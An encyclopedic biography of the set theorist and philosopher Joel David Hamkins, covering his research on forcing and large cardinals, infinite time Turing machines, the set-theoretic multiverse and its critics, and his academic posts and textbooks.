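# Joel David Hamkins: Career, Research and Writing

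## From Berkeley to the City University of New York, up to 2018

Joel David Hamkins (born 1966) is an American mathematician and philosopher who works on set theory, the mathematics of infinite collections, and the philosophical puzzles it raises. He holds the John Cardinal O'Hara chair in logic at the University of Notre Dame. Set theorists know him mostly for theorems about how one universe of sets relates to another, and philosophers for his claim that there are many such universes and no single true one. He spent more than two decades at the City University of New York (CUNY), then moved to Oxford and later to Notre Dame.

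### Sets, axioms and forcing

A set is a collection of objects, and set theorists can build numbers, functions and the rest of mathematics out of sets alone. The subject goes back to Georg Cantor, who found in the late nineteenth century that infinite sets come in different sizes. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse* (2025), Hamkins explained the smallest infinity with Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with rooms numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, all occupied. The manager can make room for a new guest by asking everybody to move up one room. If a bus with infinitely many passengers arrives, each guest moves to the room with double the old number, and the passengers take the odd rooms. A set is countable if it fits into this hotel.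 The fractions fit, but Cantor proved that the real numbers, which are all the points on the number line, do not, so their infinity is larger.

Cantor guessed that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. This is the continuum hypothesis (CH). Nearly all mathematics follows from a short list of axioms about sets called ZFC, for Zermelo-Fraenkel with the axiom of choice. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute CH, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it either (both results assume that ZFC is consistent). Logicians call such a statement independent of the axioms.

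Set theorists prove independence by exhibiting models of set theory. A model is a structure in which all the axioms hold, or informally a universe of sets. Cohen's method for making new models, called forcing, starts from one model, the ground model, and adds a new set along with everything the axioms then require. The result is a forcing extension. The simplest example adds a single "Cohen real", an infinite string of 0s and 1s that the ground model lacks. Set theorists control what the new set will look like by choosing a collection of "conditions", which are partial descriptions of it. A different collection gives a different extension, and CH may hold in one and fail in another.

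ZFC also leaves open how far up the infinite sizes go. A large cardinal is an infinite size so great that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove it exists. Measurable cardinals matter most for Hamkins's early work. An uncountable size κ is measurable if the subsets of κ can be sorted into "large" and "negligible" so that exactly one of each subset and its complement is large, no single point is large, and the intersection of fewer than κ large sets is always large. Such a sorting is called a measure. Supercompact cardinals satisfy a much stronger version of the same idea.

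### Caltech, Berkeley and fragile cardinals

Hamkins received his bachelor's degree in mathematics from the California Institute of Technology in 1988. As an undergraduate he helped develop siteswap, a notation that represents juggling patterns as strings of digits. Each digit is the number of beats until the juggler throws the same ball again, and the average of the digits is the number of balls, so 441 is a three-ball pattern. The string 543 averages four, but nobody can juggle it because all three throws land on the same beat. In 1985 Hamkins wrote a program to generate the workable patterns, and he and his fellow students Bruce Tiemann and Bengt Magnusson tried the printed results on a campus lawn. A short history on a University of North Carolina web page does not mention Hamkins. It credits three independent inventions of the notation around 1985 to Tiemann, to Paul Klimek in Santa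 Cruz, California, and to Mike Day and Colin Wright in Cambridge, England.

He went on to the University of California, Berkeley, with a National Science Foundation fellowship for the first three years, according to his CV (IUSS Pavia, 2024). He received his doctorate in May 1994 under W. Hugh Woodin, a leading figure in the study of large cardinals. Hamkins later wrote several papers with Woodin and disagreed with him about whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer.

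The dissertation, *Lifting and extending measures; fragile measurability*, deals with whether a measurable cardinal κ stays measurable after forcing, a question that comes up whenever forcing and large cardinals meet. Forcing may add new subsets of κ, which the old measure does not cover. The cardinal stays measurable if some measure in the extension covers both the new subsets and the old ones. In practice, set theorists put this in terms of embeddings. A measure on κ yields an embedding j from the universe into a universe inside it, which preserves every truth and moves κ but leaves everything below κ in place. To show that κ stays measurable, they "lift" j to the forcing extension.

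Two earlier theorems gave reason for optimism. Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that small forcing, which has fewer than κ conditions, never changes whether the cardinal κ is measurable. Richard Laver showed in 1978 that a suitable preliminary forcing makes a supercompact cardinal indestructible, meaning that it stays supercompact through a wide class of further forcings.

In *Fragile measurability* (1994), Hamkins instead built models in which κ remains supercompact but its measurability is as easy to destroy as possible. He called the measurability of κ "fragile" if it is destroyed by every forcing that adds a subset of κ but preserves the next cardinal after κ and adds no new sequences shorter than κ of ordinals below κ. Set theorists already knew this kind of fragility from inner models that contain little beyond what a given measure requires. Hamkins produced it by forcing,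 in universes with far stronger cardinals.

### Small forcing and indestructibility

Arthur Apter, another set theorist, then asked Hamkins what small forcing does to a cardinal κ after Laver's preparation. In *Small Forcing Makes Any Cardinal Superdestructible* (1998), Hamkins showed that adding even one Cohen real ruins the cardinal's indestructibility, although Lévy and Solovay's theorem suggests that small forcing would have no effect. The cardinal survives the small forcing but becomes superdestructible: any further forcing that is closed under limits of fewer than κ steps and adds a subset of κ will destroy its measurability.

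The proof uses sets that Hamkins calls fresh. A fresh subset of κ is not in the ground model, but each of its initial segments is. His key lemma is that small forcing followed by sufficiently closed forcing adds no fresh subset of κ. Suppose it did add one, τ. The small forcing adds a string h that is not in the ground model. The closure of the later forcing lets one build a branching tree of incompatible guesses about longer and longer pieces of τ, and h determines a path through that tree. The path determines an initial segment of τ, which is in the ground model because τ is fresh. But that segment and the tree together determine h, so h would also be in the ground model, which is a contradiction.

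Suppose κ were still measurable after both forcings, and let A be a subset of κ that the closed forcing added. Measurability gives an embedding j into an inner universe, which is a forcing extension of some model M. Below κ, M agrees with the ground model, so every subset of κ in M has only old initial segments. By the lemma, every such subset is old. The set A belongs to the inner universe because it is j(A) cut off at κ. The closed part of the forcing over M is too closed to have added A, so M must contain a recipe, which can be coded as a subset of κ, that produces A from the small forcing alone. That recipe is old, so A already existed after the small forcing, which contradicts the choice of A.

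Saharon Shelah had independently answered Apter's question by building one particular forcing that destroys the cardinal. In *Superdestructibility* (1998), he and Hamkins dropped the requirement that the later forcing add a subset to κ itself. They showed that after small forcing, any forcing that adds new sets and is closed under fewer than κ steps destroys the supercompactness of κ.

It follows that no large cardinal is indestructible just because it is large, since adding a Cohen real makes every large cardinal in the universe superdestructible. Hamkins called this surprising, given how much work it had taken him to make a single cardinal fragile. Woodin, whose earlier theorem inspired both results, had also needed a long iterated forcing to obtain a supercompact cardinal whose supercompactness is easily destroyed. However, if an indestructible cardinal undergoes small forcing and a later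 forcing destroys its supercompactness, some further forcing can restore it.

Over the next years Hamkins studied the cases between Laver's theorem and his own. In *Destruction or Preservation As You Like It* (1998) he showed that fragility and superdestructibility are independent. Starting from a supercompact cardinal, one can arrange both, either one alone, or neither. His *The Lottery Preparation* (2000) generalised Laver's method to strong, strongly compact and measurable cardinals, among others. At each stage of the construction, the generic filter selects one of many candidate forcings, as in a lottery. In *Superstrong and Other Large Cardinals Are Never Laver Indestructible* (2016), Bagaria, Hamkins and colleagues proved that many large cardinals, including the superstrong, huge and extendible ones, cannot have Laver's kind of indestructibility, whatever the preparation.

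### Posts, seminars and students in New York

After a year as a visiting assistant professor at Berkeley, Hamkins joined CUNY's College of Staten Island in 1995. He got tenure in 2000 and became a full professor in 2003. He also joined the faculty of the CUNY Graduate Center, which runs the university's doctoral programmes, in mathematics in 1997, computer science in 2002 and philosophy in 2013. The University of Oxford's page *Joel David Hamkins* lists a research fellowship in Kobe in 1998, a year at Carnegie Mellon in 2000–2001, another at Georgia State in 2002–2003, and later visits to Münster and Amsterdam.

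Hamkins has given two end dates for his CUNY job. In an older CV, he dated it 1995–2018, ending when he took up his Oxford chair. In his current CV, he gives 1995–2021, "with various leaves", so the two appointments overlap by about three years. He became Distinguished Professor at Staten Island in 2020, during that overlap.

Hamkins was a founding co-organiser of the CUNY Logic Workshop and helped to run it for more than twenty years. A CUNY grant supported this work from 1997 to 2000. He also founded the CUNY Set Theory Seminar. Eleven students wrote doctoral dissertations under him at the Graduate Center, from George Leibman in 2004 to Corey Switzer in 2020, and several became regular co-authors. Victoria Gitman (2007) has published at least nine papers with him. Jonas Reitz (2006) worked with him on the question of which universes are forcing extensions of smaller ones, and Norman Perlmutter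 (2013) worked with him on infinite chess.

Some of his work in these years was outside large cardinals. In 1998 he proved that every group has a terminating automorphism tower. If one repeatedly takes the group of symmetries, starting from any group and continuing through the infinite stages, the groups eventually stop changing. In three papers from 2000 and 2002, all with the philosopher Barbara Montero and the last also with Donniell Fishkind, he examined utilitarianism in worlds with infinitely many people, where adding up everyone's well-being may not give a usable total.

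### Computing past infinity

Another project began at Berkeley in 1989, when Jeffrey Kidder, a fellow graduate student, defined a kind of Turing machine that can keep computing after infinitely many steps. An ordinary Turing machine, the model of computation Alan Turing introduced in 1936, has a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing 0s and 1s according to a finite program. It either halts after finitely many steps or runs forever. No Turing machine can correctly sort all programs into those that halt and those that do not, so the halting problem is called undecidable. Kidder and Hamkins worked out the early theory of the new machines, and their notes stayed in Hamkins's filing cabinet until 1996. Hamkins and Lewis published the full account in *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (2000).

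The steps of such a machine follow the ordinals, numbers that mark positions in an order that may continue past all the finite positions. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes the first infinite ordinal, ω, then ω+1, ω+2, and later ω+ω. An ordinary program covers every step that has a step just before it. Step ω has no such predecessor, so Kidder's machines need a separate rule for it and for every other limit step:

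- The head goes back to the first cell, and the machine enters a special "limit" state.
- A cell that has settled on 0 or 1 keeps that value.
- A cell that has gone on flipping between 0 and 1 without end gets the value 1.

Computation then goes on as usual until the next limit.

With this rule, an infinite-time machine can easily solve the ordinary halting problem by simulating the given program step by step. If the program halts, the machine outputs Yes. If it never halts, the machine reaches step ω in the limit state, where its instruction is to output No. In the same way, the machine could check every even number above 2 and then report whether all of them are sums of two primes. Hamkins and Lewis showed that, by nesting such searches, the machines can decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic.

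They got further by using the rule for flipping cells. An infinite string of 0s and 1s can code an ordering of the whole numbers, and the machine can test whether that ordering is a well-order, in which every non-empty collection has a least element. The machine keeps a current guess at the least element and switches a certain cell on and off again each time it revises the guess. At the next limit, that cell contains 1 if the guess kept changing for ever, which means there is no least element, and 0 if the guess settled. If it settled, the machine erases the element it found and repeats the search on what is left. If every element is eventually erased, the ordering was a well-order.

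Every computation on an infinite-time machine either halts at some countable stage or ends up in a loop. No infinite-time machine can decide the halting problem for infinite-time machines. Perhaps the oddest result is the "lost melody" theorem: there are infinite strings that a machine can recognise on its tape but can never write itself, much as a person may recognise a tune but be unable to sing it.

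Nobody proposes to build these devices, and Hamkins and Lewis set the physics aside to ask what is mathematically possible. The model is still in use. *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025) credits Hamkins and Lewis with introducing it, which is a little unfair to Kidder, since Hamkins's own 2002 article, also titled *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, credits Kidder with the original definition.

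### A halting problem that is almost always easy

Hamkins also worked on the ordinary halting problem. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006), he and Alexei Miasnikov, a colleague at CUNY's City College, proved that a simple algorithm gives the right answer for almost all programs, meaning that the share of n-state programs it handles approaches 100% as n grows.

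Their warm-up calculation finds the share of programs that have no halt instruction. These programs never halt, so the halting problem is trivial for them. A program with n states needs 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol read (0 or 1). Each instruction gives the next state, which may be any of the n states or "halt", the symbol to write and the direction to move. That makes 4(n+1) options per instruction and (4(n+1))²ⁿ programs in all. Without "halt", each instruction has only 4n options, so the share is (n/(n+1))²ⁿ. This is 14.9% for ten states and 13.7% for a hundred, and it approaches 1/e², about 13.5%, as n grows.

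To get from 13.5% to nearly all programs, Hamkins and Miasnikov used the left end of the tape. In their model the head starts on the left-most cell, and the tape is infinite to the right. If the head tries to move left from the left-most cell, it falls off, and the computation stops without officially halting. When n is very large, a program will rarely repeat a state in, say, its first thousand steps. When it enters a new state, the earlier steps have not determined that state's instructions, so exactly half of the possible programs move left from there and half move right. The head therefore moves like a random walker who tosses a coin at each step.

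Half of all programs fall off the edge at the first step. About an eighth move right, left and left, and fall off at the third, and about a sixteenth fall off at the fifth. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a walk of this kind eventually reaches the edge with probability one, but the chance of having fallen off passes 99% only after more than 6,000 steps.

So the algorithm runs the program until it halts, falls off or repeats a state, which takes at most n steps. If the program halts or falls off, the answer is known. If it repeats a state, the algorithm gives no answer, but such programs make up a vanishing share of the total.

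This does not contradict Turing, since the small remainder still contains all the hard cases, and presumably most programs anyone would want to write. The typical program in this count falls off the tape before doing anything interesting. The proof also depends on the machine model. It fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, another standard choice, because the machine cannot fall off. "We admit that this situation is unsatisfactory", Hamkins and Miasnikov wrote, because results about computability should not depend on such details. For two-way tapes they could guarantee a solution to the halting problem only for the 13.5% of programs without a halt instruction, and they left open whether one can always solve it for more than half.

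## The set-theoretic multiverse: many universes of sets or one

Forcing, the method behind Hamkins's early theorems on large cardinals, also led him to his best-known philosophical claim. In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), published in the *Review of Symbolic Logic* in 2012, he argued that there are many universes of sets, all of them real, and that the continuum hypothesis holds in some and fails in others. On the more common universe view, there is one true universe, in which every question about sets has a definite answer. Hamkins's claim grew out of two mathematical projects, one on what forcing can change and the other on how to undo forcing.

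### Buttons and switches

Modal logic is the logic of "possible" and "necessary". Hamkins and the logician Benedikt Löwe applied it to forcing in *The modal logic of forcing* (2008). They called a statement φ possible (◇φ) if it is true in some forcing extension of the current universe, and necessary (□φ) if it is true in all of them.

A switch is a statement, such as CH, that further forcing can always make true or false again. A button is a statement that forcing can make permanently true. One example is the statement that the set of all real numbers in the current universe is countable. This is false in the current universe, but forcing can add a list that pairs those numbers with the whole numbers, and no later forcing removes the list. Every statement of set theory is a switch, a button or the negation of a button.

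Hamkins and Löwe asked which general laws possibility and necessity obey under forcing. Whatever is necessary is true, since a universe counts as a trivial extension of itself, and necessarily necessary, since an extension of an extension is an extension. A less obvious law is ◇□φ → □◇φ, meaning that if forcing can make φ permanently true, φ remains possible whatever other forcing comes first. Suppose that forcing with P would make φ permanent, but one forces with Q first. Forcing with P afterwards still gives the same result as P followed by Q, where φ holds. Together with a basic rule about implications, these laws make up a system called S4.2. The main theorem is that, if ZFC is consistent, the laws of forcing provable in ZFC are exactly those of S4.2.

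The hard part was to show that no other laws hold. If a law does not follow from S4.2, it fails in some finite diagram of abstract worlds, with arrows from each world to the worlds accessible from it. Hamkins and Löwe showed how to copy any such diagram into set theory. They started from the constructible universe L, which Gödel built in stages, admitting at each stage only the sets definable from earlier ones. L has infinitely many unpushed buttons and infinitely many switches, and forcing can push any button or flip any switch without affecting the others. Buttons represent irreversible moves in the diagram, and switches represent reversible ones. Combining them suitably gives statements about sets for which the law fails in L, as it does in the diagram.

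A particular universe may obey further laws. Hamkins had shown in 2003 that ZFC, if consistent, is consistent with a "maximality principle": any statement that forcing could make permanently true is already permanently true. A universe that satisfies this principle obeys a stronger system, S5. Hamkins and Löwe explained in *Moving up and down in the generic multiverse* (2012) that the forcing laws of any universe lie between S4.2 and S5.

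### Undoing forcing

Jonas Reitz, as Hamkins's student, asked how to undo forcing. Laver, and independently Woodin, had proved that every ground model is definable inside its forcing extensions, and Laver's proof used earlier work by Hamkins. One can therefore search from within a universe for its "grounds", the universes from which forcing could have produced it. Reitz and Hamkins introduced the ground axiom, which states that the universe has no ground except itself. L satisfies the axiom, but Reitz showed that every universe can be extended to one that also satisfies it, with any chosen initial part of the original left unchanged, so the axiom implies little about what a universe is like.

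With Gunter Fuchs, they developed this into set-theoretic geology. A bedrock is a ground with no deeper ground below it, and Reitz built a universe without one. The mantle is the part that all the grounds share. Hamkins liked the idea that beneath the effects of past forcing there might be a highly regular core, an "ancient paradise". The subject's first main theorem counts strongly against this. It shows that every model of ZFC is the mantle of some other model, so a mantle need not be especially regular.

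In 2011 nobody knew whether a universe could have two bedrocks. Toshimichi Usuba later proved that any two grounds have a common ground below them, so a universe has at most one bedrock. A unique bedrock fits the universe view rather well, and researchers who hold that view have also worked on set-theoretic geology.

### The case for many universes

Hamkins bases his philosophical argument on what set theorists do. For half a century they have built models of set theory with chosen properties, such as CH being true or false, or a particular pattern of infinite sizes. Independence turned out to be common, and no small set of natural axioms has settled the independent questions. The opposite result would have been evidence for a single universe. Anyone who believes in one universe has to explain away the others, although set theorists have worked in them for years and found nothing missing.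 Hamkins thinks it simpler to accept that they exist.

Much of the dispute is about whether the universe of all sets, V, has forcing extensions. On the universe view, V cannot have them because it already contains every set. Hamkins compares this answer to the claim that −1 has no square root. That is true in the real numbers, but the mathematicians who calculated with √−1 anyway were glimpsing the complex numbers.

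He supports the comparison with a theorem. Inside any universe V, one can define a structure that has the same truths as V and does have a forcing extension. So a set theorist who writes "let G be generic" and then reasons in the extension will never go wrong. A believer in one universe can reply that the theorem explains why the extensions merely seem to exist. Hamkins grants that this position is coherent and that set theory cannot prove him right, but he claims that his own view makes better sense of the experience.

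He also appeals to geometry. Geometers long believed they were studying the only possible space. They first met non-Euclidean geometries as simulations inside Euclidean space, for example by taking "line" to mean a great circle on a sphere. Only later did they accept them as geometries in their own right.

Hamkins calls his view "Platonism about universes" because he holds that each universe exists in the same sense in which believers in one universe think theirs does. He is therefore not a formalist, someone for whom mathematics is only the manipulation of symbols. *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025), the introduction to a journal special issue, describes all universes in his multiverse as on a par. This slightly overstates his view, since he wrote that people may prefer some universes to others.

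### Why the continuum hypothesis counts as settled

Koellner (2011), in *The Continuum Hypothesis*, called CH one of the most central open problems in set theory. Hamkins thinks it is a mistake to call it open. Every universe of sets has a forcing extension where CH fails, obtained by adding many real numbers. It also has one where CH holds, obtained by adding no real numbers, only a one-to-one pairing of the existing ones with the elements of the smallest uncountable cardinal. Both extensions preserve large cardinals. Set theorists can therefore turn CH on and off like a light switch, and for Hamkins the answer to the CH question is everything they know about how to do this and what else they can arrange at the same time.

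This answer is neither yes nor no. In *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?*, Hamkins (2012) argued that the kind of solution most people had hoped for is unattainable. In a "dream solution", somebody finds a new principle about sets that everyone can see is true, then proves that it implies CH or its negation. Hamkins argued that set theorists would stop finding the principle obvious once they saw such a proof. They have worked for decades both in universes with CH and in universes without it, and a principle that ruled out either kind would contradict that experience. He compared it to an "obviously true" principle implying that midtown Manhattan, where he lived, does not exist.

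His main example is an argument that Chris Freiling published in 1986. Suppose a function f assigns to each real number x a countable set f(x) of real numbers, and two darts thrown at the number line land at x and y. Since f(x) is countable, y will almost surely not be in it, and by symmetry x will almost surely not be in f(y). Freiling therefore proposed as an axiom that for every such f there are numbers x and y with y not in f(x) and x not in f(y). This axiom is equivalent to the failure of CH. If CH holds, the real numbers can be ordered so that each has only countably many before it. Let f(x) consist of x and everything before it. Of any two numbers, the earlier one belongs to the set assigned to the later one, so the axiom fails.

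Freiling had carried out both steps of the dream solution, but few mathematicians accepted his solution. They objected that the dart story assumes sets behave well with respect to probability, and they knew of many sets that do not.

A second example is the principle that a larger set always has more subsets. It does not decide CH, but it gets the same reaction. Many mathematicians find it obvious, but set theorists almost never do, because they know it fails in Cohen's original model where CH is false. In that model, sets of the two smallest infinite sizes have equally many subsets.

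This argument is a prediction about how mathematicians will react. It gives good reason to doubt that any principle will win agreement in this way, but it does not show that CH lacks a truth value, because people could fail to recognise the right axiom when they see it.

### Woodin's search for one universe

Woodin, Hamkins's former supervisor, asked which picture of the universe would have the best structure, rather than looking for a dream solution. His first answer was that CH is false. Assuming certain conjectures, he showed that any theory of one part of the universe implies this if the theory is complete enough to withstand forcing. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, also by Koellner, describes a parallel case for CH, which depends on a further conjecture.

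Woodin later came to favour CH because of a proposed universe called Ultimate-L. Gödel's L has a very clear structure and satisfies CH, but it is too thin to contain a measurable cardinal, and most set theorists reject the idea that it contains every set. Set theorists have built similar universes that can contain some larger cardinals, but still larger ones always turn up that do not fit. Barton (2021) explains in *Indeterminateness and 'The' Universe of Sets* that Woodin showed this would stop at supercompact cardinals, because a universe of the right kind that contained one would inherit all the larger cardinals too. If Ultimate-L exists, the axiom that V is Ultimate-L would answer the known independent questions, and no large cardinal could refute it.

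This is the strongest reason to think that there may be only one universe. But believers in one universe do not agree on which it is. Some prefer forcing axioms, which express the idea that the universe is as rich as possible, and most of the forcing axioms that settle CH make it false. Hamkins observes that comparing these candidates already means taking several universes seriously. He replies to Woodin that an attractive universe is not enough, and that someone still has to explain how set theorists' experience of the other universes could be an illusion. He wrote that the universists have "a shining city on a hill", but that multiversists have travelled widely and know it is not the only one.

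Woodin also argued against a more modest pluralism, which counts a statement as true if it holds throughout the "generic multiverse". This consists of one universe and all those that can be reached from it by forcing and undoing forcing. Given enough large cardinals and another of Woodin's conjectures, one could then compute a large class of truths about all sets from the truths about a limited fragment of the universe. Woodin thought the world of sets must be too rich for that. Hamkins replies briefly that he finds the generic multiverse worth studying but does not define truth in this way.

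As Hamkins points out, the two sides agree on every theorem. They disagree about what the theorems describe and, he suspects, about which questions set theorists should work on next.

### Multiverse axioms and the natural numbers

Hamkins also proposed a list of principles about how large the multiverse is. Several of them concern what one universe looks like from another:

- Every universe has all its forcing extensions.
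- Every universe looks like an initial part of a much taller one with the same truths.
- Every universe is countable from the perspective of another.
- Every universe is ill-founded from the perspective of another, meaning that its ordinals contain an endless descending sequence.
- Every universe is a countable part of a larger one in which all sets are constructible, as in L.

He expected many set theorists to find the fourth principle "abhorrent". It applies even to the natural numbers. The natural numbers of one universe may, when viewed from another, include extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

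Hamkins and Victoria Gitman showed in *A natural model of the multiverse axioms* (2011) that the principles are at least compatible, provided ZFC is consistent. Their miniature multiverse consists of all the countable models of ZFC that are "computably saturated". Roughly, this means that if any finite number of conditions from a computable list can be met by some object in the model, then a single object in the model meets them all. For example, the list might require an object to be a whole number, greater than 0, greater than 1, and so on. Some whole number meets any finitely many of these conditions, so a saturated model has one that meets them all, which is the kind of extra number the fourth principle requires. Neither the collection of all models of ZFC nor the collection of all countable ones satisfies the axioms. *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020) describes Gitman and Hamkins's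 multiverse as "flat", because its universes do not themselves count as models of the multiverse axioms.

Hamkins doubts that even the natural numbers form a single definite structure. Giuseppe Peano proved that his axioms describe exactly one structure, but his proof relies on the notion of an arbitrary set of numbers, which Hamkins thinks varies from universe to universe. He gives the same reply to Donald Martin, who argued that any two concepts of set must agree because one can compare them level by level. Hamkins says the comparison needs the shared background that is in dispute. On a 2024 episode of the podcast Mindscape, *Joel David Hamkins on Puzzles of Reality and Infinity*, he called the "and so on" in "0, 1, 2, 3, and so on" hopelessly vague.

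### Objections

Believers in one universe can resist Hamkins's analogies. V is supposed to include every set, whereas nobody supposed that the real numbers include every number-like thing. Barton also cites a contrast with geometry drawn by the logician Georg Kreisel. In second-order logic, which can quantify over all subsets of a domain, the other axioms of geometry still leave Euclid's parallel postulate open. The corresponding axioms of set theory give CH the same truth value in every model, even if nobody knows which. Hamkins's answer to Martin applies here too, since "all subsets" again assumes a fixed background. Barton thinks the two sides have reached a standoff, which seems right.

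The objections to Hamkins's doubts about the natural numbers are harder to answer. Koellner examined his position in *Hamkins on the Multiverse* (2013). According to Barton, Koellner suggested that Hamkins's replies rest on the sweeping principle that a notion has a determinate meaning only if first-order axioms can pin it down. First-order logic is the standard kind, whose statements are about objects and not arbitrary collections of them.

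In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koellner also raised a general problem for the broadest kind of pluralism. Some models of arithmetic satisfy the statement "arithmetic is inconsistent". To show that such models exist, the pluralist must assume that arithmetic is consistent, and so relies on a definite answer to a question that, on the pluralist's view, has none. The pluralist can be a pluralist about the background theory as well, but then the same problem recurs at the next level, and so on without end. Koellner called the resulting view a "moving target".

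Hamkins had accepted part of this in advance. He stated his multiverse axioms informally because no theory of a single universe can refer to all the others, and he did not expect anyone to see the whole multiverse from inside one universe. This explains why the view is hard to state but does not remove the difficulty.

Barton (2016) argued in *Multiversism and Concepts of Set* that if "finite" has no fixed meaning, neither does "model of ZFC", so the claim that every such model is a universe becomes indeterminate. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and what counts as an axiom or a proof depends on what counts as finite. Barton suggested that the radical view should be "algebraic", with set theory studying whatever structures fit its axioms, much as group theory does, without specifying which objects it is about.

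One of Hamkins's own theorems is a problem for this response. In *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013), he and Ruizhi Yang showed that two models of set theory can have exactly the same natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, and still disagree about which statements of arithmetic are true of them. So even "this structure satisfies these axioms" may have no fixed meaning. Barton and Waxman, in *Is the radical multiverse view coherent?*, conclude that the algebraic version does not work. They see two coherent alternatives. Hamkins could accept that the natural numbers are determinate, or he could confine himself to "feasible" fragments of ZFC, which would move his view away from what set theorists actually do.

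These objections are much weaker against what Hamkins says about CH, because one can hold that the natural numbers are fixed and still think there are many universes, with CH true in some and false in others.

### Potentialism and a different history

Defenders of the multiverse want to talk about all universes while denying that any single standpoint covers them all, which is awkward. Potentialism offers a way around this by holding that the universe of sets is never complete and saying "there could be a set" instead of "there is a set". Barton and Williams (2021) describe the usual method, which treats the gradual unfolding of sets as a space of possible worlds.

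Hamkins and the philosopher Øystein Linnebo worked out the modal logic of several versions, again using buttons and switches. The laws depend on how the universe grows. A universe that only gets taller, level by level, satisfies a system stronger than S4.2, because one of any two later stages extends the other. Growth by forcing can branch, so in general only S4.2 is guaranteed.

In a 2025 preprint, Hamkins took a potentialist approach to ultrafinitism, which rejects or doubts the existence of some finite numbers because they are too large for anyone to reach. In this approach, the numbers available at any stage come to an end, but there could always be more.

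He had returned to CH the year before, in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2024). Newton and Leibniz developed calculus with infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than every ordinary fraction. They never made clear what these were, and later mathematicians did without them. Hamkins imagines a history in which the early theory was clearer and calculus came to be based on the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals. Mathematicians would have wanted to know that there is only one such system, as there is only one system of real numbers. ZFC alone does not guarantee this, but with CH one can prove it for the standard construction. Mathematicians might then have adopted CH as an axiom that calculus needs, and later seen universes where it fails as curiosities.

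If so, what mathematicians find obvious about sets depends partly on historical accident. That is awkward for anyone who wants to infer the true axioms from their intuitions. It also limits the dream-solution argument, whose conclusion would then be about the history set theory happened to have rather than about CH itself.

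## Oxford, Notre Dame and the books, since 2018

Hamkins wrote much of his work on potentialism, and his alternative history of the continuum hypothesis, after moving from a mathematics department to philosophy departments. In September 2018 he joined the University of Oxford as Professor of Logic in the Faculty of Philosophy and Sir Peter Strawson Fellow at University College. In January 2022 he moved to the University of Notre Dame as John Cardinal O'Hara Professor of Logic. Oxford dates his professorship 2018–2021, while his CV lists 2018–2022. The January move would explain the difference. He kept secondary affiliations at Oxford until 2025.

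### Posts and students

His main post at CUNY was in mathematics, although he also spent two half-years as a visiting professor of philosophy at New York University. At Notre Dame he belongs to the philosophy department and holds a concurrent post in mathematics. He has taught courses there on infinity, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, modal logic, and the philosophy of computability and AI. In the autumn of 2026 he was teaching a course on games, outlined in *Philosophy and Logic of Games, Notre Dame, Fall 2026* (Hamkins, 2026).

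The move changed his teaching more than his research. He told the University of Notre Dame that he likes it best when a philosophical question leads to a mathematical analysis whose result raises new philosophical questions. Most of his papers since 2018 still prove theorems, but *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2026), written with Theodor Nenu, is largely historical. Turing's original machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a real number. He proved that no machine can determine whether a given machine will ever print a particular symbol, such as 0, but he did not state the halting problem in its modern form. Its undecidability follows easily from what he proved, so the answer to the title's question depends on how strictly one reads it.

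At Oxford, Hamkins organised a national set theory conference in December 2019. In 2020, during the pandemic, he founded the Oxford Set Theory Seminar, which people anywhere could join online. Two of his Oxford students completed doctorates in 2023, Sam Adam-Day in mathematics and Nuno Maia in philosophy. His CV also lists two doctoral students in mathematics, Emma Palmer and Wojciech Wołoszyn, without completion dates. Two of his Oxford master's students continued to work with him. Davide Leonessi became his co-author on infinite games, and Clara List went on to a doctorate at Hamburg that Hamkins co-supervises.

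His first doctoral student at Notre Dame was Bokai Yao, who finished in 2023. Together they studied set theory with urelements, objects that are not sets but can be members of sets, and found that a natural principle about them is as strong as a supercompact cardinal. Yuanshan (Tom) Li is a more recent student there.

Yao is now a professor at Peking University, where Hamkins gave ten lectures on set theory in June 2025 and has been Guest Chair Professor since 2026. The appointment runs until 2029 according to his CV, but until 2028 according to *A Conversation on Philosophy, Mathematics, and the Mysteries of Infinity* (Hamkins, 2026), his November post about an interview with Yao. Hamkins plans to spend his summers in Beijing.

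### Three textbooks

Hamkins published the first book of his own, *Proof and the Art of Mathematics*, in 2020, having earlier co-edited a research volume at CUNY. He wrote it for undergraduates who can calculate but have not yet learned to write proofs. He starts with statements a beginner might want to see proved, from number theory, geometry, games and infinity, and teaches the methods as they come up, whereas many courses on proof writing start with the rules of logic.

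An early chapter gives several proofs that n² − n is always even. One writes it as n(n − 1), a product of two consecutive numbers, one of which must be even. Another uses the fact that n people can form (n² − n)/2 pairs, which must be a whole number. The first proof generalises to the product of three consecutive numbers, which is always a multiple of 6, and the second to counting larger groups. The student learns that a second proof of a known fact can be worth having because it leads to a different generalisation.

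The book won the Mathematical Association of America's 2024 Daniel Solow Author's Award, which recognizes undergraduate teaching materials. Its companion, *Proof and the Art of Mathematics: Examples and Extensions* (2021), contains worked solutions to many of the exercises. Hamkins often continues past the answer to see what else he can prove with the same idea, which makes the companion useful to students working alone.

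*Lectures on the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2021), written for students of mathematics and philosophy, grew out of Hamkins's Oxford lectures, whose recordings have had about 75,000 views. Hamkins organizes the book by mathematical topic, whereas introductions to the subject often cover one school of thought at a time. Its chapters cover numbers, rigour, infinity, geometry, proof, computability, incompleteness and set theory, and he discusses philosophical positions as they arise from the mathematics. The last chapter presents the multiverse view alongside its rivals.

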